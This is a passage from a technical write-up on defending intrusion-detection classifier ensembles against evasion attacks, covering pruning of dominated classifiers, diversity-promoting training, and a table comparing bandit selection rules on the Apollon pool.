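Before adjusting the shares, the owner can remove any classifier that another member of the pool matches or beats in both accuracy on ordinary traffic and resistance to every attack in the transfer table. Moving its share to that member never makes the result worse against those attacks. In Paya and colleagues' tests, naive Bayes was far less accurate than the decision tree on ordinary CIC-IDS-2017 traffic and did no better under any of the three attacks, so it is an obvious candidate for removal, though a full transfer table should confirm this. Removing a classifier that fails on different inputs from the others could still help an attacker who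 tailors the attack to each input.

*StratDef* tries to avoid near-duplicates by taking the highest-scoring model from each family, such as neural networks or decision trees. This did slightly better than taking the five highest-scoring models regardless of family. But Alatawi's tests showed that family is only a rough guide to which models are near-duplicates. Testing all the classifiers on the same altered inputs and comparing which inputs each gets wrong is more reliable.

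The owner can also train the classifiers to differ. To stop the trees in a random forest from relying on the same few features, Yang and Chen give each feature a weight when a tree chooses how to split the data. The weight is lower if the feature is cheap to change or if changing it is likely to turn a malicious label into a benign one. They estimate that likelihood at each split as

|p₁ − p₂| · n / N,

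where p₁ and p₂ are the malicious shares on the two sides of the split, n is the number of training examples that reach it and N is the total. A split that 40% of the examples reach, with malicious shares of 90% and 10%, scores 0.32. The method discourages trees from relying on the same vulnerable features, but those are often the features that best identify malicious inputs.

### Why spread alone is no defence

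A high effective number of classifiers does not help if they all share the same weaknesses. Adding a very weak classifier raises this number but gives the attacker an easier target.

The table compares the rules on Apollon's pool, using clean accuracies and assuming the bandit always ranks the forest highest. The last column also gives the success rate of an attack that always fools both tree-based models and none of the others.

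| Rule | Errors per million ordinary inputs | Effective number of classifiers | Share of forest and tree together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest alone | 400 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.01 | 2,500 | 2.2 | 94% |
| Limit of 80% on tree-based models | 5,000 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 10% floors, without naive Bayes | 7,700 | 1.9 | 80% |
| Exp3, γ = 0.1 | 8,500 | 1.2 | 94% |
| Shares by rank | 33,800 | 4.1 | 60% |
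| 10% floors for all | 40,700 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Equal shares | 81,000 | 5.0 | 40% |

The entropy bonus has a higher effective number than the 80% limit but stops far fewer of these attacks. Equal shares stop the most but make about 200 times as many errors on ordinary traffic as the forest alone. They would also lose their advantage against an attack that fooled all five classifiers.

### Which remedies have faced evasion attacks?

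None of the studies behind these remedies tested them with a bandit choosing among classifiers under evasion attack. Hadiji and colleagues, and Patil and colleagues, ran simulations with ordinary rewards and no attacker. Rathbun and colleagues and *StratDef* tested against evasion attacks, but calculated the selection shares in advance.

The closest test is L. T.'s thesis on Apollon, in which adding classifiers helped more than changing the selection rule. It is easy to estimate how many errors a minimum selection probability for each classifier would add on ordinary traffic, but nobody yet knows how many attacks it would stop in a system like Apollon.
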